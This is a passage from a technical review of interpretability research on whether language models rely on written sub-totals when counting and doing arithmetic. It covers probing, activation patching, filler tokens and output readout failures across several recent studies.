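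They trained a separate probe for every token position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems, and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no equations with the first set. In Qwen2.5-7B, the best probe on the states before the chain of thought read B correctly 50.5% of the time and A 17.9% of the time. Within the chain of thought, both figures reached 100%. The other eight models showed the same pattern, although in Qwen2.5-32B the early figure for B was 67.4%. On a version of the task with an irrelevant third variable, no probe on Qwen2.5-7B read that variable correctly more than 44% of the time, which suggests that this model computed little beyond what it needed. The evidence for this is weaker in Qwen2.5-32B, where the best probe reached 64%.

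Kudo and colleagues then used activation patching to test what the answer depends on. They copied in states from a problem with different numbers, one equation and four layers at a time, while keeping the surrounding text fixed. Patching the chain of thought changed the final answer to that of the other problem, while patching the question had little effect. The most telling result for sub-totals concerns the 5 in "A = 1 + 5", which is the value of B. If the model recalculated B there, patching the written "B = 2 + 3" should change the 5. But only patching the written "B = 5" had a strong effect, so the model seems to have taken the figure from its own text.

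Qwen2.5-7B also solved 99.5% of the problems when it wrote only the two results, B = 5 and A = 6, compared with 77.8% when it wrote A = 6 alone. This comparison resembles the one between prompting for sub-totals and prompting for a direct answer. The gain alone doesn't show that the written 5 mattered, since the extra forward passes could also have helped.

*Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) reports that replacing an intermediate value in the text often changed the final result to the one the new value implied. The researchers also compressed intermediate results into special tokens that a person can't read, with no obvious loss of accuracy. Models may therefore need somewhere to store a sub-total, but it may not have to be a printed number.

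The patching results also raise a doubt about longer sums. Patching worked on the equation the model was writing or the last one that stated the value it needed, while patching earlier mentions had little effect. In these problems, one recent figure was always enough. A total over five days needs five figures at once, which the experiments didn't test.

### A re-test with minimal pairs

Shalev Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, questions what the probes can show. The criticism rests on minimal pairs, prompts that differ in a single token, so any difference between the later states must come from that token. In three of the four models tested, a probe trained on such differences read a digit from the question at the last token of the prompt with an average accuracy of 79% to 88%. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reached 12% to 27% there, and at most 52% after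 training on more than 45,000 questions. An ordinary probe can therefore miss a digit that is present. Nor does a correct reading show that the model computed the value, because a probe that reads "5" before the chain of thought might have found a computed B or only traces of the 2 and the 3.

Shalev Merin repeated the arithmetic experiment in Qwen2.5-7B with tests to separate these cases. One test compares the probe's score with the best score that copies of the input digits could give. Another changes plus to minus, which should turn a computed sum into a difference. A third, the clamp, removes anything that copies an input digit, then overwrites only the part of the state that encodes a candidate value and checks whether the output changes to match.

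| Qwen2.5-7B | Kudo and colleagues | Shalev Merin |
|---|---|---|
| Probe reads B before the chain of thought (%) | 50.5 | 64 |
| Probe reads A before the chain of thought (%) | 17.9 | 32 |
| Direct answers correct (%) | 77.8 | 69 |

The states before the chain of thought held more than copies of the digits, but the information did not clearly follow the change from plus to minus. In a shorter format ("b = 5, a = 6"), patching the whole state at the end of B's equation changed the written B in 96% of pairs. Patching only the copied digit did so just as often, while the clamp on B itself did so in 2%. So the model mostly took an input digit from that position, not a finished B. Even so, for replies with a chain of thought, the tests can't show whether the model already holds B before it starts to write.

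Shalev Merin learned more about direct answers by using pairs of problems with the same answer. For example, one problem has A = 1 + B and B = 5, and the other has A = 2 + B and B = 4, so A is 6 in both. If the model carries B's value forward from its equation, copying the states after that equation from the second problem into the first should produce 1 + 4 = 5, which is not the answer to either problem. Shalev Merin replaced the states at all five positions between B's equation and the token before the answer, in every layer. The model gave the predicted answer in only 0.2% to 0.3% of pairs, compared with 88% to 90% when the digit's own token in B's equation was patched.

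The model doesn't seem to carry B forward on its own, which agrees with Kudo and colleagues. But pairs with equal answers can't be used to test whether it carries a finished A. In pairs with different answers, the same patch gave the other problem's answer in about 8% of cases, below the threshold set in advance. Most of that effect came from the "=" just before the answer, so some early trace of the total remains possible.

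When Shalev Merin applied the clamp at the written digit of B, the model changed A to match in 81% of pairs. The paper treats this as a nearly guaranteed result that shows the method works, but it also matters for sub-totals, because a model that took A straight from the question would have left A unchanged. Together with the patching of "B = 5", it is good evidence that Qwen2.5-7B uses a written sub-answer in this task. The claim that no sub-answer exists before the chain of thought is weaker, because it relied on probes, which can miss a sub-answer that is present. The re-test also covers only one of the nine models and only single-digit problems.

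In Shalev Merin's direct-answer arithmetic problems, the model combined the digits only in the last few of its 28 layers. In counting, by contrast, the last item in a short list of fruit names already holds a count that the model can use before it has written anything. The model can therefore count a short list without writing sub-totals, and a model that relies on written figures in arithmetic may not rely on them there. If this view is right, reliance should be strongest on lists that are too long for the internal counter but have parts short enough for it. This prediction holds whether or not the input has to mark where those parts begin.

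## The view that writing sub-totals helps for other reasons

Qwen2.5-7B did better on Kudo and colleagues' arithmetic problems when it wrote the value of B before the value of A, but it may not have used the written B. It could have used the extra forward passes to work on the problem, regardless of what the text contained. Or it may already have had the answer in its internal states and needed to generate some text before it could output the right digit.

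Under both explanations, the model gets the total directly from the log, not by adding the sub-totals. The explanations differ on why a direct answer goes wrong. The model may lack the computation to finish counting before it has to answer, or it may have a readout problem, where it finishes counting but prints a different number.

### Extra positions to compute in

A model can store results in its internal states at a dot just as it can at a digit, and later positions can use them. Suppose that after the shop's log the model writes only three dots and the total, 24. It could count Monday's lines at the first dot, Tuesday's at the second and Wednesday's at the third, then add the three counts at the position that produces the total.

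Such filler has to come after the log, because at each position the model can use only the text up to that point. It lets the model do more computation in parallel but not more steps in sequence, because a dot doesn't carry a result back to the first layer as a written 9 does. Counting by day suits this, because Tuesday's count doesn't depend on Monday's and the model can work on both at once.

Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use filler. They trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters from scratch on a task called 3SUM. The model receives a list of two-digit codes and must decide whether any three of them add up to zero in both digit places, counting only the last digit of each sum. For the list 01, 10, 73, 27 the answer is yes, because the first digits of 10, 73 and 27 add up to 10 (1 + 7 + 2) and so do the second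 digits (0 + 3 + 7).

A list of 12 codes contains 220 triples but only 66 pairs, so the model can use one dot per pair. One layer adds the two codes at each dot, the next checks whether a third code completes the triple, and the answer position checks whether any dot found a match. The model reached 100% accuracy with dots but did poorly without them, even after five times as many training steps, and the gap widened as the lists grew to 12 codes.

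Their other task is closer to the shop's, because the answer is a count. The model has to report how many pairs of codes add up to zero. Each code has been disguised by a shift that appears only in the last token of the input, so the model can't do the work as it reads. The filler was the disguised input repeated with dots in between, and accuracy reached 94%.

The 3SUM model learned to use the dots only with unusually detailed training data, in which Pfau and colleagues mixed the dot sequences with worked solutions that listed every pair sum in a fixed order. The model had to do this same computation over the dots. Worked solutions that varied with the problem, as human reasoning does, were not enough. Ordinary text contains few fixed-order solutions, so they thought language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler. In earlier tests on common question-answering and mathematics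 benchmarks, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 did no better with filler than with direct answers. Chain-of-thought prompting was already raising scores in that period, so extra positions alone are a poor explanation of those gains.

Some later models do benefit from filler. In December 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research reported that it raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on competition mathematics problems that the model had to answer without a chain of thought.

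### How much filler could explain

Greenblatt's result removes the objection that language models can't use filler, but it doesn't show that a model treats a written sub-total as filler. A model that can compute at empty positions may also use the value of a sub-total, such as a 9, when one is written there. The result also concerns competition mathematics, not counting. The shop's prompt adds very little text, perhaps a dozen tokens for three day names, three figures and punctuation, whereas in 3SUM the number of dots grew with the square of the list's length.

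Theory gives no reason to prefer either explanation for such short replies. Pfau and colleagues point out that a transformer with filler tokens stays inside the class $\mathsf{TC}^0$, even if the number of those tokens grows polynomially with the input. A transformer that writes only three or five figures also stays inside $\mathsf{TC}^0$.

Those who think the steps matter can point to experiments in which changing a written value changed the answer. Some of these are weaker evidence than they seem. When researchers patch the internal states at a written "B = 5", they also replace any hidden work the model did at that position, so a changed answer doesn't prove that the printed digit mattered. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* avoids this problem by replacing the digit in the text, and filler dots could not have produced the changed results it reports.

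Counting experiments also provide evidence that extra tokens are not enough. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* tested 77 models with reasoning switched on and off. The median model used 224 times as many tokens with reasoning on, but the median change in the longest list a model could count was zero. The paper also measured how many swaps of objects 13 of the models could follow, and reasoning raised that number by a median factor of 4.6.

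The results are the opposite of what we would expect if extra positions were the main benefit. A model can count different stretches of a list in parallel, but it has to follow swaps one after another. Filler adds no sequential steps, so it should help more with counting than with following swaps. The paper's own explanation is that a model can write down where each object is, whereas a list of identical items contains nothing to link a running count to. The comparison isn't a pure test of filler, though, because a model that is writing out steps may have little capacity left for hidden counting.

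### A count that the model holds but does not print

At the end of a forward pass, the model turns the internal state at the last position, a vector $h$, into a score for every possible next token. Each token $t$ has a stored vector $w_t$, and its score is

$$\text{score}(t) = w_t \cdot h$$

Suppose the model stores its count along a direction $u$ that is at right angles to every digit's vector $w_t$. Then $w_t \cdot u = 0$ for each digit, so changing the count does not change the digits' scores. A probe can still read the count, because researchers train it to find $u$.

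In *The Right Answer, the Wrong Direction*, Garcia (2026) reports almost exactly this arrangement in models from three families, with 0.4 to 14 billion parameters. The task was to output the number of times an animal appeared in a short passage. Probes predicted the count with an $R^2$ above 0.99, where 1 is perfect. The cosine between the probe's direction and the digits' vectors never exceeded 0.032, where 0 is a right angle. Garcia then tried several repairs on Qwen3-8B.

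| Qwen3-8B | Correct when only digits 1–9 are allowed (%) | Correct in free generation (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 13.7 | 7.2 |
| Vectors of the nine digits retrained | 60.7 | 0.0 |
| Small add-on trained in the attention layers | 96.0 | 83.1 |
| Probe's reading supplied to the output | 98.7 | 96.0 |

The 83.1% comes from a model trained on three tasks together. Retraining the nine vectors helped a lot when the model had to choose a digit, but not at all when it could write anything. Garcia concludes that part of the problem is how earlier layers pass on the count.

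Writing text before the answer may avoid this obstacle. In chat format, Qwen3-8B gave the right digit 22% of the time when the digit had to be its first token, and 91% of the time when it could write a longer reply. Garcia takes this as a sign that generating several tokens bypasses the poor readout. The comparison exaggerates the effect, because the model tended to start with its reasoning marker rather than a digit.

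Another of Garcia's results is hard to reconcile with the geometric explanation. On counting questions in more natural language, the cosine was just as close to zero (0.015), yet Qwen3-8B answered 88.7% of them correctly. Its later layers must have converted the count into digits, so a right angle at an early layer doesn't by itself explain a wrong answer.

In *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs*, Venkatesh (2026) attributes the wrong counts to a specific late component. Given the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces, Llama-3.2-1B always answered 8 and Llama-3.2-3B always answered 14. Venkatesh applied the model's output step to the states at intermediate layers to see which number ranked highest at each stage. In the smaller model, the top number changed from 12 to 8 at one block in layer 14, although a probe could still read the true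 count there. Venkatesh interprets this as the block overwriting a correct count.

The evidence for that is incomplete. The number that the block replaced was 12, not 10. When Venkatesh switched the block off, the model got the count wrong at all six list lengths tested. The larger model came closer after Venkatesh replaced a late block's output with an average from other prompts, answering 11, 11 and 13 instead of 14 for lists of 10, 11 and 12 words. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars made this model count a ten-word list correctly. A sub-total prompt that also changes the layout of a list could therefore raise accuracy through the layout alone.

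The same kind of repair does not work on other models. *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon* (Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models with 14 to 72 billion parameters on the same 1,300 lists of 3 to 15 items. In one comparison, Qwen2.5-32B counted every list of ten correctly but only 5% of lists of eleven, for which it tended to answer 12. When the models were wrong on lists of common words, a probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled labels.

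Two Qwen models and Gemma 2-27B shared this weakness on odd-length lists. Ait Hou and colleagues reversed and halved the output of a late block in each model, which corrected 20% to 25% of those errors in the Qwen models but only 5.5% in Gemma. In a wider test on Qwen, the same change corrected 84 answers but made 182 correct ones wrong. So models may make the same mistake for different reasons, and a single faulty block is unlikely to explain counting errors in general.

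Datta, Marreddy and colleagues (2026), in *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression*, reach a conclusion similar to Venkatesh's by testing how models count letters within words, such as the p's in "apple". Models with 2 to 9 billion parameters answered in a single forward pass, and the correct count was always 1, 2 or 3. Accuracy was close to the 33% expected from guessing, and the Gemma and Qwen models mostly answered 1. According to Datta and colleagues, early and middle layers encode the count and a few components in the last layers suppress it. This is weaker evidence about lists, because several letters often share one token.

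### Readable does not mean used

A successful probe shows that something in the internal states varies with the count, but that something may be the length of the prompt. In a list of one repeated word, the length rises with the count, and Venkatesh's probes for such lists use only 13 prompts, one for each length from 3 to 15. Garcia varied passage length, spacing and the number of distracting animals separately from the count, so prompt length is a less likely explanation for Garcia's results.

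A high $R^2$ can also hide many wrong counts. The measure compares the mean squared error (MSE) of the readings with the variance of the true values:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{MSE}}{\text{variance}}$$

For Qwen2.5-1.5B, Venkatesh reports an $R^2$ of 0.977 at the layer where the wrong answer takes hold. The whole numbers from 3 to 15 have a variance of 14, so this $R^2$ gives a mean squared error of 0.32 and a typical error of 0.57. If the errors follow a bell curve, rounding the reading to the nearest whole number would give the wrong count about 38% of the time. Garcia and Ait Hou and colleagues also report how often the rounded reading is exactly right, which $R^2$ alone doesn't show.

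Even when a probe reads the true count exactly, that doesn't show that the model uses it. Ait Hou and colleagues trained a second probe on the same states to read the number that the model was about to print. When the model's answer was wrong, this probe succeeded only 40% to 76% of the time. In those cases the printed number was harder to read than the true count, so how easily a probe can read a number is evidently a poor guide to its influence on the output.

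*A minimal probe* tested that influence in six open-weight models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. The researchers changed the count that a probe could read from the state at the last position of the prompt, and the answer stayed the same in nearly every case. Copying the whole state from another prompt transferred that prompt's answer, or at least its first token. The state therefore contained the answer, but the part that the probe read did not control it.

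When the researchers instead shifted the count at every item in the list, from the middle layers onwards, the answer moved by 0.2 to 0.5 per unit of shift in three of the six models. Random changes of the same size had little effect. These three models seem to use the counts held at the items, even though they do not use the readable copy at the end of the prompt. The other three did not respond to the shift.

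### Short lists and long lists

A better readout can help only if the model already has the right count. The evidence that models often do comes from short lists, with at most 15 items in the studies by Garcia, Venkatesh and Ait Hou and colleagues. *A minimal probe* also looked at lists too long for the model to count, and found no exact count at any layer it tested. In five of the six models, the reading at the earliest layer tested still rose with the true count on these lists, but at only 0.3 to 0.5 of the rate on shorter ones. At the last layer, the reading fell as the true count rose.

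If the shop's log had 300 lines, the model might not have a correct total to print, and making the total easier to read out wouldn't produce one. If sub-totals helped there because the parts were short enough to count, the model would have to get the total from the sub-totals, as the first view claims.

Readout problems can even be a reason to write sub-totals and use them. After Garcia retrained the digits' vectors, Qwen3-8B gave the right digit for 96% of counts of 1 or 2, but for only 30% to 51% of counts from 4 to 7. The probe read both groups almost perfectly. If small numbers are easier for a model to print, dividing a list into small parts lets it print a count for each part and add those counts, instead of trying to print a large count directly.

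Readout alone could matter more when the model has to pick out some items and ignore the rest, as when the shop asks only for damaged goods. *A minimal probe* mixed target items with distractors, and direct answers were right only 10% to 48% of the time, even though the same models easily handled these counts in uniform lists. In three of the six models, a probe recovered the exact count more often than the model printed it, so those models held information that their direct answers did not use. The study did not test whether writing sub-totals would have recovered that information.

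### Wrong steps before right answers

If a model can reach a correct answer after writing wrong steps, it may not need the steps. In *To Think or Not to Think*, Kothapalli, Fatahibaarzi and colleagues (2025) found many such cases on a puzzle with random words. The hidden rule takes two words, joins their second halves and moves every letter one place along the alphabet. The model has to work out the rule from examples and apply it three times, writing two intermediate words and then the answer. Each application can use the original words or words produced earlier.

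After fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts, Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct answered 44 of 10,000 other prompts correctly. Both intermediate words were wrong in 72.7% of those 44 cases, and both were right in only 4.5%.

Defenders of written steps can reasonably reply that in 40 of the 44 cases, the correct answer did not depend on the first intermediate word, so a mistake there did no harm. The rule also discards the first half of each word it uses, so an intermediate word can contain wrong letters that don't affect the answer. And a model that fails 99.56% of the time is weak evidence of how a competent one works. Both steps were correct in 36.5% of the 1,551 cases that the model with 1.5 billion parameters got right, and in about 80% of the 6,752 that the model with 7 billion got right.

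The larger models' results don't prove that they used the steps, since the same skill could produce correct steps and correct answers separately. About 30% of the 7-billion-parameter model's wrong answers came after two correct steps. Kothapalli and colleagues did not edit the steps to see whether the answers changed.

Wrong sub-totals can still add up to the right total, as 8, 8 and 8 do for the shop. A correct total after wrong sub-totals is therefore evidence against the model's reliance on them only if they add up to a different number. Even then, the model may have relied on them and reached the correct total through an adding mistake.

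In 2025, Anthropic reported another kind of mismatch, between a Claude model's explanation of how it had added two numbers and the method it had used. When asked, the model described the school method of adding the ones and carrying the 1. Inside the model, the researchers found one pathway that estimated the size of the sum and another that worked out its last digit.

The model gave this account after it had answered, so the account, unlike a sub-total, could not have influenced the sum. The model can also rely on sub-totals without adding them by the standard written method. If it combines 7, 9 and 8 by estimating the size of the total and working out the last digit separately, the total still comes from the sub-totals.

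## The view that the input must be divided as well

On this view, a sub-total prompt helps only if the input already shows where each part begins and ends. A model counting Tuesday's returns can find the right nine lines because the shop's log has a heading for each day. If the log had no headings and the user asked for a sub-total for every eight lines, the model would have to find the boundaries as well as count between them.

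The main evidence comes from Hasani and colleagues, who gave models lists of one repeated noun, some divided into parts by vertical bars. They also traced how a count gets from one part of the list to the total.

### Four prompts for the same list

Each list repeated a single fruit or animal name, such as "mango" or "horse", and the model had to report the number of items. The researchers wrote two prompts for plain lists, with only commas between the items, and two for divided lists.

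- Plain list, total only: count the objects and print the final answer.
- Plain list, steps: the same instruction plus the sentence "Let's count step by step."
- Divided list, total only: count the items in each part, add up the counts, and print only the final answer.
- Divided list, sub-totals: the same, but print each part's count on its own line before the final answer.

They kept the parts short enough for each model to count reliably. The open-weight models got parts of 6 to 9 items. GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Pro, which they tested on longer lists, got parts of 15 to 25. The table gives the percentage of totals that were exactly right.

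| Model | Items in list | Plain, total only | Plain, steps | Divided, total only | Divided, sub-totals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11–20 | 38 | 45 | 20 | 95 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 24 |
| Llama 3 8B | 11–20 | 80 | 29 | 8 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41–50 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 50 |
| GPT-4o | 91–100 | 24 | 26 | 11 | 86 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 91–100 | 20 | 60 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41–50 | 4 | 5 | 75 | 52 |

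Asking GPT-4o for steps on a plain list raised its accuracy by 2 percentage points, while dividing the list with bars but without written sub-totals lowered it by 13. Using both bars and written sub-totals raised accuracy from 24% to 86%. Hasani and colleagues conclude that neither is sufficient alone.

Combining bars with sub-totals made little difference on lists that a model could already count. Llama 3 8B went from 80% to 84% on lists of 11 to 20 items, and Gemma 3 27B got every list of that length right without help. Gemma 3 4B did slightly better on those lists with "step by step" alone (99%) than with bars and sub-totals (96%). Gemma 2 2B, a very weak model, also gained little and reached 18% at best.

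Bars without written sub-totals often lowered exact accuracy, most of all for Llama 3 8B, which fell from 80% to 8%. On lists of 41 to 50 items, though, bars reduced Llama's average error from 11.9 to 6.6 items and Qwen2.5-7B's from 10.5 to 6.4, even though almost none of the totals were exactly right. Gemma 3 27B's average error rose from 4.9 to 12.7.

The form of the division also matters. In a test on Qwen2.5-7B, the researchers either labelled the parts ("part1: apple, apple") or separated the parts with slashes and the items with spaces. When the model wrote sub-totals, it got 77% of lists of 21 to 30 items right with labels and 46% with slashes, compared with 61% with bars. The shop's day headings are most like the labels. But the labelled lists also kept the commas between items, so the labels may not account for the whole difference.

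### Two models that break the pattern

On plain lists of 51 to 60 items, "step by step" raised Gemini-2.5-Pro's accuracy from 52% to 95%, so this model did not need the input to be divided. It also did well on divided lists when it printed only the total. But Gemini-2.5-Pro is a reasoning model, so it may have counted each part in its trace first. If so, the bars helped by suggesting a plan for its hidden reasoning, and its "total only" results are not direct answers.

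The mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B did better without written sub-totals on every divided list longer than 20 items. On lists of 31 to 40, it got 89% right without them and 75% with them. Hasani and colleagues suggest that specialised training taught it to combine the part counts internally. It may also have written out its working despite the instruction, as Claude Sonnet 4.6 did when *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* asked it for a bare number. The other mathematics model, DeepSeekMath-7B, followed the usual pattern.

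Hasani and colleagues argue that models fail on long lists because they run out of layers to count in. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's results are also evidence against this explanation. On plain lists of 11 to 20 items with no steps, it was right 95% of the time, compared with 38% for Qwen2.5-7B. The two models have the same architecture and number of layers, so the difference must come from training or from what they wrote. Ait Hou and colleagues likewise point out that theories of what transformers can count don't explain why different model families give different wrong numbers for the same list.

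### How the count gets from a part to the total

The researchers used CountScope, the patching method that reads a count from a token's internal states, on lists divided by bars. Near the end of each part, the states held the number of items in that part, not in the list so far, so the running count restarts after each bar. The last comma in each part held the count reliably. The last item held it clearly in the first part, but in later parts the count was weaker there and stronger at the bar.

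In the prompts that Hasani and colleagues print, the last comma comes before the last item, so the model's state at that comma cannot yet contain the length of the part. It probably encodes the number of the next item.

The prompt for this test mentioned that bars separated the groups but asked only for a single number. The layout can therefore make the count restart without a request for sub-totals. This may explain why bars alone did so much harm. Once the count has restarted, the last item no longer holds a count of the whole list, so the model has to collect the part counts and add them up before it prints the total, with nowhere to write them down.

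The researchers tested whether the end of a part matters by masking its last item and last comma and measuring how far the probability of the correct count fell. A fall is weak evidence about where the count is stored, because the mask hides an item as well. A model that recounted a seven-item part from scratch would find only six items, and the probability of "7" would fall for that reason alone.

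When Qwen2.5-7B wrote the count for the second part, it attended most strongly to the last item and last comma of that part, mainly in layers 19 to 23 of its 28 layers. Just before writing the total, it attended strongly to all the written sub-totals and only weakly to the list. Llama and Gemma3-4B also attended to the end of the relevant part when they wrote a sub-total, though in different layers.

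Attention shows which positions a model draws on, but not whether the information from them affects the output. Hasani and colleagues therefore used attention knockout, which blocks a chosen attention head from passing information between chosen positions. In Qwen2.5-7B, blocking heads in layer 22 did the most damage, with head 13 mattering most for the sub-totals and head 1 for the total. The model thus seems to use different heads to fetch a part's count and to combine the written counts. Many heads with strong attention had little effect when blocked one at a time, perhaps because others could take over.

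The most direct evidence for reliance comes from a swap between two lists. Suppose that the model has written these sub-totals:

| | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 7 | 4 | 8 | 19 |
| Second list | 5 | 6 | 3 | 14 |

The researchers exchanged the internal states at the second sub-total between the two replies, then let the model write the totals. The first total changed from 19 to 21 (7 + 6 + 8) and the second from 14 to 12 (5 + 4 + 3), as they would if the model added up what was stored at the written lines. If it had taken its totals directly from the lists, they would have stayed the same. Across many pairs of lists, the model's preferred totals shifted in the same way.

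This is good evidence that the total depends on information held at the written lines, but it doesn't show that the model reads the printed digits. The exchanged states covered layers 18 to 24 at the colon, the space and the partition number, and the colon and space come before the sub-total. The model may therefore store the count just before printing it, then use the stored count for the total.

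All of these experiments used lists divided by bars. They show how Qwen2.5-7B counts such lists, but not that it would fail to build the same chain from a plain list if it had to write sub-totals.

### Where the totals go wrong

Hasani and colleagues argue that dividing the list removes any fixed limit on how much a model can count, as long as each part stays short. But in their tests, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy with bars and sub-totals fell from 95% on lists of 11 to 20 items to 24% on lists of 41 to 50, even though the parts did not get longer.

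The formula $p^k q$ roughly estimates how much accuracy should fall from having more parts alone. The shorter lists had two or three parts, so an accuracy of 95% on them implies that the model counted about 97% to 98% of the parts correctly, if it never made an adding mistake. A list of 41 to 50 items has five to eight parts. At the same accuracy per part, the model should have got 81% to 92% of those totals right.

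An accuracy of 24% implies that the model counted only about 75% to 84% of the parts correctly, again assuming perfect addition. Something other than the number of parts must therefore lower accuracy as the list grows. The model may confuse parts that look alike, or it may be worse at adding six numbers than two. GPT-4o came closer to the prediction. Based on its 96% accuracy on lists of 51 to 60 items, it should have got 92% to 96% of the lists of 91 to 100 items right, but it got 86%.

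The size of the errors suggests that most failures come from miscounting the parts, not from adding the counts. GPT-4o's totals for the longest divided lists were off by 0.18 items on average, including correct totals as zero. Since 14% of the totals were wrong, the wrong ones were off by about 1.3 items on average. Skipping a whole part would have made a total wrong by at least 15. Qwen2.5-7B's wrong totals on lists of 41 to 50 items were off by about 2.9, which is also less than the length of the shortest part. Miscounting a part or two by one item would produce errors of this size, but so would some addition mistakes.

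A researcher can separate the two kinds of error by scoring the sub-totals and the addition separately. Let $S$ mean that every sub-total is correct, and $R$ that the printed total equals the sum of the printed sub-totals. Then

$$P(\text{total correct}) = P(S)\,P(R \mid S) + P(\text{not } S \text{ and total correct})$$

Suppose a model writes correct sub-totals for 80 of 100 logs and adds them correctly for 76 of those 80. The product of the two step accuracies is $0.80 \times 0.95 = 0.76$. If 82 of its totals are correct, six of those 82 must have come after at least one wrong sub-total.

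Those six are worth reading one by one. If the printed sub-totals add up to the correct total, the miscounts have cancelled, as with 8, 8 and 8 for the shop. If they don't, the model may have used the direct route. A gap of zero doesn't rule out that route, because a model that counts the log correctly in two separate ways will print figures that agree.

The comparison works only if the researcher measures the accuracy of addition on replies with correct sub-totals. If the measurement includes all replies, the product can differ from the accuracy of the total for a reason unrelated to decomposition, such as long lists being harder both to count and to add up.

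The parts of an ordinary document may also be too long. The researchers had to know in advance how many items each model could count, but a shop's list of Saturday returns may exceed that number. *Contextual Counting* (2024) includes a small test of GPT-4o on input with marked regions that were not sized to suit the model. The model had to give the counts in four regions, with four worked examples in the prompt and 30 test sequences at each length.

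| Sequence length | Counts only (%) | Copies out each region first (%) | Also keeps a running count (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 19 | 62 | 94 |
| 256 | 11 | 52 | 59 |
| 512 | 2 | 21 | 21 |

GPT-4o mostly failed at the first condition, which is close to a bare sub-total prompt on divided input, without the final addition. The boundaries marked where each region was, but the regions were still too long for the model to count. Writing out the working helped a lot at the shortest length and much less at the longest.

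### The condition that nobody ran

Hasani and colleagues varied both the list and the instruction, but not independently. The results for GPT-4o on lists of 91 to 100 items leave two gaps:

| | Total only (%) | "Count step by step" (%) | Required sub-totals (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 24 | 26 | not tested |
| Divided list | 11 | not tested | 86 |

The comparison within the second row is a fair test of whether writing out the sub-totals helps. Both prompts tell the model to count each part and add up the counts, and they differ only in whether it prints the sub-totals. Accuracy was 75 points higher when it did. Some of that gain might come from the extra tokens, but the swap experiment makes it unlikely that the printed lines were only filler, at least in Qwen2.5-7B.

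The comparison between the rows is much less informative because the instructions differed too. With a plain list, the model got a general request to count step by step, and it could choose poor steps or go straight to the final answer. With a divided list, it had to print a figure for every part. The difference between 26% and 86% may therefore come from the bars, the more exact instruction, or both. The study didn't test a plain list with required sub-totals, so it shows only that a vague request for steps usually fails on undivided input, not that a sub-total prompt does.

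A similar problem affects the "total only" column, where the prompt for divided lists contains instructions that the prompt for plain lists lacks. Venkatesh used a better control in tests with repeated words. Each new separator was tested with two prompts, one that kept the instruction unchanged and one that named the separator, to distinguish the effect of layout from the effect of wording.

The missing condition is awkward to build with lists of one repeated word. A prompt could ask for a sub-total after every ten items, but every sub-total except the last would be 10, and the model could write those without counting anything. The difficulty would then be working out how many groups there are, not counting within them. The shop's log would make a better test. One version could have day headings, and the other could print the date on each line instead. The same prompt would ask for each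 day's count in both, so that only the layout differed.

### Models that make their own groups

Hou, Zorzi and Testolin (2025) come closest to the missing condition in *Sequential Enumeration in Large Language Models*. They tested GPT-5, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Llama 3.3 70B and the reasoning model QwQ-32B on undivided lists. One task was to give the number of times a word or letter appeared in a list, and the other was to write a word or letter a given number of times, from 10 to 100.

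The prompts set four conditions. In the first, the model had to count openly, using numbers, markers or any other symbols it liked. In the second, it received no guidance. In the third, it could count "in your mind" but not on the page. In the fourth, it had to answer without counting. The table gives the average error across all the tasks, as a percentage of the correct number.

| Model | Counts openly | No guidance | Counts "mentally" | Must not count |
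|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 | 8 | 9 | 17 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 21 | 69 | 103 | 132 |
| QwQ-32B | 138 | 171 | 90 | 79 |

Open counting helped Llama most. It made very little difference to GPT-5, perhaps because GPT-5 could count in its hidden trace regardless of the prompt. QwQ-32B did worse when it counted openly than when it was told not to count. In the writing task, its errors came from copying a correct list out of its trace without counting again.

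The best models were almost perfect at writing a list of the right length when they wrote out the count, but accuracy dropped sharply when they had to count a list that someone else had written. The second result is the relevant one for an aggregation task. Clearly instructing models to write out the count did not make them reliable on undivided lists.

In one reply, GPT-4.1 was counting a list that contained the word "storm" 60 times. It copied the list correctly, split the copy into groups of ten, and marked the running count after each group as 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60. It then stated that there were seven lines, added seven tens and answered 70. The groups and the addition were correct, but there were only six groups. If the list had come in numbered parts, the model would have had the number of figures to add. The reply also fails the reliance condition, because its last running count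 was 60.

Models sometimes succeed with groups they create themselves. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the letter J exactly 70 times by working in seven numbered groups of ten. GPT-4.1 made only three errors in the writing task when it had to count openly, but two were in replies where it worked in groups instead of numbering each item.

These results suggest that finding the groups is itself a source of error, as the view predicts. But they don't fill the gap in the other study, because Hou and colleagues let the model choose its own marks and never required a sub-total for each part. The researchers also couldn't separate copying mistakes from counting mistakes in the counting task. In another reply, GPT-4.1 correctly counted the 32 letters in its copy, but the copy didn't match the original.

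Written steps work well on some undivided inputs. When Shan and colleagues required a list of every record before the total, Qwen3-8B met all their criteria on 297 of 300 passages, each with at most ten records. In Zhang and colleagues' letter-counting experiment, written steps helped GPT-4o mini far more when commas and quotation marks separated the letters than when the letters ran together.

The pattern suggests a weaker version of the view that is easier to defend. A written count needs units that the model can pick out. If the model writes something for each item, commas or separate records divide the input enough. If it writes only one figure for each group of items, it also needs a way to tell where each group ends.

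### Line breaks without a request for sub-totals

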